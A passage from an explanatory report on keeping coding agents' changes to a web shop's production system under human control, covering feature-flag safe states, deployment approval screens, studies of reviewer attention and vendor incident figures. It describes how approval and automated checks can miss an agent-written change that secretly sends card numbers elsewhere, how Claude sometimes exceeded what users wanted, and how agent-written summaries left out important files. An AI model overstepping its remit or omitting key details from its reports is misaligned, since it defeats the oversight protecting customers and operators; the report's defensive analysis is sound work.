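Switching something off also doesn't undo what it has already done. If the new checkout page charges customers twice, the shop still has to refund them after turning it off. In February 2026, Cloudflare deployed a clean-up job that mistakenly began withdrawing customers' internet addresses. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that an engineer stopped the job at 18:46 UTC, but restoring the last of about 1,100 blocks of addresses took until 23:03. The job was an ordinary code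 deployment, so a deployment gate could have held it.

A better rule for the web shop is to record a safe state for each flag and let on-call engineers return the flag to that state without approval. Any other flag change needs approval from a second person.

| Setting | Safe state | On-call engineers may | A second person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkout page | Off, while the old page still works | Turn it off | Turning it on, or showing it to more customers |
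| Fraud check | On | Turn it on | Turning it off |
| Largest voucher discount | The last approved value | Restore that value | Any other value |
| Database that receives new orders | None that is always safe | Change nothing alone | Any change |

The shop needs to test the safe states, ideally each time it deploys a change to code behind the flag. Safe states also go out of date. Once the team deletes the old checkout page, the flag in the first row has no safe state, and the team should remove the flag after checking that nothing still reads it.

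Restoring a flag to its previous setting after an emergency also needs approval. If an engineer turns off a new page and the agent then writes a fix, turning the page back on would release that fix, which is a new decision even though the flag was on before the emergency.

It is harder to decide whether the agent should be as free as the engineers to switch features off. It could react to an error sooner than a person, but it could then change production by itself, and might remove the new checkout page for every customer because it misread a graph. Letting the agent switch features off resembles giving it the rollback tool in Anthropic's design, where people approve the procedure in advance. The shop could allow this for a few tested flags, through a tool that accepts only the flag's name and can only restore the safe state. For everything else, the agent can ask the engineer on call.

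## What approvers see and how carefully they look

Most of the controls described so far end with a person who can approve or refuse a change. Premise 7 is that this person can tell a harmful change from a sound one. Their ability to do so depends on what they see and how long they spend looking.

Suppose the agent's voucher fix also changes the address the payment page sends card numbers to. A colleague has merged the fix without noticing this change, and the deployment is waiting for a release manager to approve it.

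### The approval screen

GitHub's instructions for approving a deployment don't mention a comparison with the version in production, test results, or whether an agent wrote the change. The workflow run's page identifies the commit and lists the other jobs, so the release manager can at least see that the image was ready. If the tests ran in a separate workflow on the pull request, their results are on another page.

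A reviewer can select several waiting environments at once, so one click may approve both staging and production. The reviewer doesn't have to write a comment.

On GitLab, the approver finds the deployment on the environment's page and clicks its status badge. GitLab then lists the eligible approvers, the number of approvals given and required, who gave them, and the history of approvals and rejections. None of these details describe the change being deployed.

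Argo CD shows how the manifests differ from the live cluster, but for the voucher fix the only difference is a new image digest. The commit it shows is from the configuration repository, and its author may be the build job's bot.

| What the release manager wants to know | GitHub | GitLab | Argo CD with manual sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the change will go | On the approval form | On the environment's page | On the application's page |
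| Which commit | On the run's page | In the list of deployments | The configuration commit, not the code |
| What differs from the live version | Compare two commits by hand | Compare two commits by hand | The manifests only |
| Whether the tests passed | On the run's page or the pull request | In the pipeline | In the application repository |
| Whether an agent wrote it | On the pull request | On the merge request | In the application repository |

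Approvers can't always tell whether an agent wrote a change, since a local agent's work appears under the developer's name. The most useful thing for them to see is how the new version differs from the live one, because one deployment may include several merges. To see the new payment address, the release manager has to find the commit that is running now, compare it with the new one, and read the result. Someone with a queue of deployments could easily skip this.

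### The older research on change approval

The best-known evidence on whether approvals catch problems predates coding agents. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports on the surveys of software teams that became the DORA research programme. Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, deployed less often, took longer to deliver each change, and recovered more slowly from failures. The surveys found no link between outside approval and the share of changes that failed. The book recommends review by a teammate, supported by automated checks.

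These are correlations, and an organisation with fragile systems may have added approvals because its changes kept failing. The finding is still a concern for the web shop, because its release managers may know as little about the code as an advisory board would. They don't direct agents, so they are independent of whoever asked for the change. A colleague who works on the same code but neither wrote nor requested the change is a better approver, if one is available.

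### Code review when the volume doubles

Most of the evidence since coding agents came into use concerns code review. Code reviewers have the changed lines on screen, but deployment approvers usually have to look for them, so applying these results to deployment approval probably overstates how well it works.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with enough months of activity to analyse, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

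People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

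The drop in human reviews had little visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and the merge rate went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. Perhaps the missing human reviews hadn't been catching much, or the automated reviewers caught the same faults. But counting reverts may miss a change that quietly widens a permission, because it does what its author intended and people may never revert it. He and colleagues claim only evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and note that their measures miss production incidents.

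The same study gives some reason to doubt that reviewers trusted agents too much. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of human review on AI-generated code, though He and colleagues found no such difference. The main problem at this company seems to have been the volume of work to review.

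In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in open-source projects had no recorded review. But in repositories where they could compare the two, agents' pull requests went unreviewed less often than people's (29% against 35%). Their counts imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

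People took part differently in reviews of agents' and humans' pull requests. Among pull requests with a review, people reviewed without any AI reviewer in 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by humans. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's work. A reviewer who asks for a fix may have read the code closely or may only have seen that a check failed.

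*On Autopilot?* (2026) found less scrutiny of changes that a person and an AI tool wrote together. Of those merged, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, although they presumably knew less about what they were changing.

An organisation that tracks only how many changes get a review could miss a decline in the quality of those reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined over 2,000 repositories, mostly from AI developers. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the share with a human review stayed near 80%, but by mid-2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 rate. With detected AI use, they had fallen to 36%. But regular contributors were submitting nearly three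 times as much code, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before, spread over more lines.

### A release manager's hour

Suppose the release manager can spend 60 minutes a day on approvals. Looking up the last deployed commit, the pull request and the test results takes two minutes each time. With *n* approvals a day, the time left to read each change is:

```
reading time = 60 / n − 2 minutes
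```

With 10 approvals a day, the release manager can spend four minutes reading each change, but with 20, only one minute. Doubling the volume cuts the reading time per change by three quarters because looking things up for each change takes as long as before.

The changes may also get bigger. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. At those sizes, the release manager's review time would fall from about seven seconds a line to one. If the approval screen already showed everything, 20 approvals a day would leave three minutes for each, which is less than before but three times as long as with the lookup.

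### What happens when people approve commands all day

Users of Claude Code, a local coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users approve carelessly, because most of the commands are probably safe.

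To test approvers' attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

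Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own code. Because a release manager responsible for the web shop has more at stake and sees far fewer requests, they would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more worrying, since someone who has approved 50 sound deployments in a row may also stop expecting a bad one. However, the experiment didn't include deployment approvals.

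Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. It does suggest that they pay more attention to an occasional question about what the agent will do than to a stream of individual commands.

Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used auto mode by default. A developer who relies on it will see fewer prompts, so code review may be the first time a person examines what the agent did.

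### Vendor figures

Several companies that sell software tools have published larger and more alarming numbers. The *AI Engineering Report 2026* from Faros, which sells engineering analytics, uses telemetry from 22,000 developers to compare each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. It finds that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review in the quarters of highest use. This is a relative increase, so the share of changes that went unreviewed can't be calculated from it.

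paddo takes the figure to mean that a third more changes now reach production unread. But Faros counted merges, and a merged change may still wait at a deployment gate. In the tenth of the data that tracks deployments, weekly deployments fell by about 11%. Agents acting on their own also opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the figure mostly reflects people working with AI tools.

Faros also reports that the ratio of incidents to pull requests more than tripled. This seems to conflict with the flat revert rate at He and colleagues' company, but both findings could be right because He and colleagues didn't measure incidents. Faros found the same decline in teams with strong engineering practices and presents this as evidence against DORA's 2025 survey, which concluded that such practices protect teams from AI's drawbacks. As Faros argues, surveys can lag behind what happens in production,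 but its own comparison can't establish that AI caused the incidents.

Two vendor surveys report managers' impressions. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, a debugging company, in which 81% said their organisation had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. The survey also found that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it. paddo describes a New Relic survey of 200 leaders, of whom 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code when they reviewed it, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. If these impressions are accurate, agents write code that convinces reviewers but fails later, which premise 7 rules out. However, paddo notes that the New Relic survey doesn't match any reviewed change with a later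 failure.

In June 2026, the hosting company Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. An undated Vercel post, *Agentic Infrastructure*, had put the share at over 30%. According to paddo, the June figure includes previews, which are temporary copies of a site for reviewing a change, and agents create many of them. The figure therefore doesn't show how much agents send to production, but it suggests how quickly requests could pile up if a person had to approve every deployment.

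### Asking less often and showing more

One response is to ask for fewer approvals and give the approver better information. A job that runs before the gate could find the last deployed commit, list every change since, and post the comparison on the run's page. It could also flag changes to permissions, database structure, outside addresses and the pipeline. The approver would have to write down why the release is safe, perhaps in the change ticket.

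The shop should generate this summary with a program that the agent can't edit. If the agent writes the summary, it may leave out the important file, as agents sometimes did when Hossen asked them to list what an approval should cover.

Fewer approvals don't in themselves give each change more attention. If the release manager approves one daily release containing 20 changes, the lookup happens once, leaving 58 minutes, or just under three minutes per change. Flagging makes a bigger difference. If two of the 20 changes are flagged, the release manager can spend 20 minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the others.

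This approach would miss harmful changes that no rule flags. A rule about outside addresses would catch the new destination for card numbers only if the program recognised the address, which it might not if the code assembled it from several parts. An incorrect voucher calculation would probably count as routine and get its one minute of review. Combining changes into a daily release also delays urgent fixes and makes it harder to find the change that caused a failure. A busy approver can enter "routine fix" as the written reason every time, or have an agent write it.

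### Replacing approval with staged rollout and rollback

The alternative is to stop relying on approvers and use automated checks, staged rollout and automatic rollback instead.

Large companies deploy far more often than the web shop's release manager could approve. According to paddo's summary, Stripe deployed its payment APIs 5,978 times in one year, or about 16 times a day. At six minutes each, approving those deployments would have taken more than an hour and a half every day. Stripe automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, and the APIs were still available over 99.999% of the time, although Stripe hasn't disclosed how many of the rollbacks were false alarms. Amazon deploys first to one machine, then to one small region, and takes most of a week to deploy everywhere. Netflix compares the new version with the old one statistically, so nobody has to watch a graph.

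These methods catch faults that a person reading code would struggle to see, such as a crash that happens only under heavy traffic. But as with configuration changes, they miss faults that don't affect the measurements. For example, if the payment page also sends card numbers to a second address, customers can still pay and errors don't rise.

Rolling back the payment page also can't retrieve card numbers that have already been sent out. paddo notes that turning off a flag doesn't refund customers, and gives sent emails and mobile apps that customers have installed as other examples of things that can't be undone.

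Automated checks can examine a change before release, but they have trouble determining whether anyone authorised it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A deployment check might similarly detect a new payment address but fail to establish whether anyone had asked for it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

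The table compares the approaches on five changes the agent might make.

| Change | Approver with flags and a comparison | Automated checks, staged rollout and rollback |
|---|---|---|
| The shop crashes under heavy traffic | Probably misses it | Catch it if an early stage has enough traffic |
| Vouchers apply twice | May miss it, since it looks routine | Catch it only if the shop tests or monitors discounts |
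| Card numbers go to a second address | Catches it if a rule flags the address | Probably miss it, unless a check blocks new addresses |
| A database column disappears | Catches it if a rule flags the deletion | May notice, but can't restore the data by rolling back |
| The program's cloud role gets wider permissions | Catches it if a rule flags the change | Miss it unless a check forbids the permission |

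If automated checks replace human approval entirely, the claim that a coding agent cannot reach production by itself also fails. However good the checks are, an agent that can merge its own changes can then get any change that passes them to customers without a person approving it.

The web shop can combine the two by sending every deployment through a staged rollout and asking the release manager to approve only the flagged ones. Code review is then the only point where a person decides on the unflagged changes, so the rules for main have to require it. The shop also has to keep the flagging rules where the agent can't change them, for example in a custom rule on the production environment that lets unflagged deployments through and holds the rest for a person to approve.

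The shop could check whether those approvals reflect careful review by adapting an idea from Bodkin and colleagues. They propose that independent auditors at AI companies select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people can't, the company pauses any release that depends on the work. The paper reports no trial of this proposal. The shop could pick one approved deployment at random each month and ask the release manager what it changed and why it was safe. If the release manager can't answer, the shop should reduce the number of approvals or allow more time for each.
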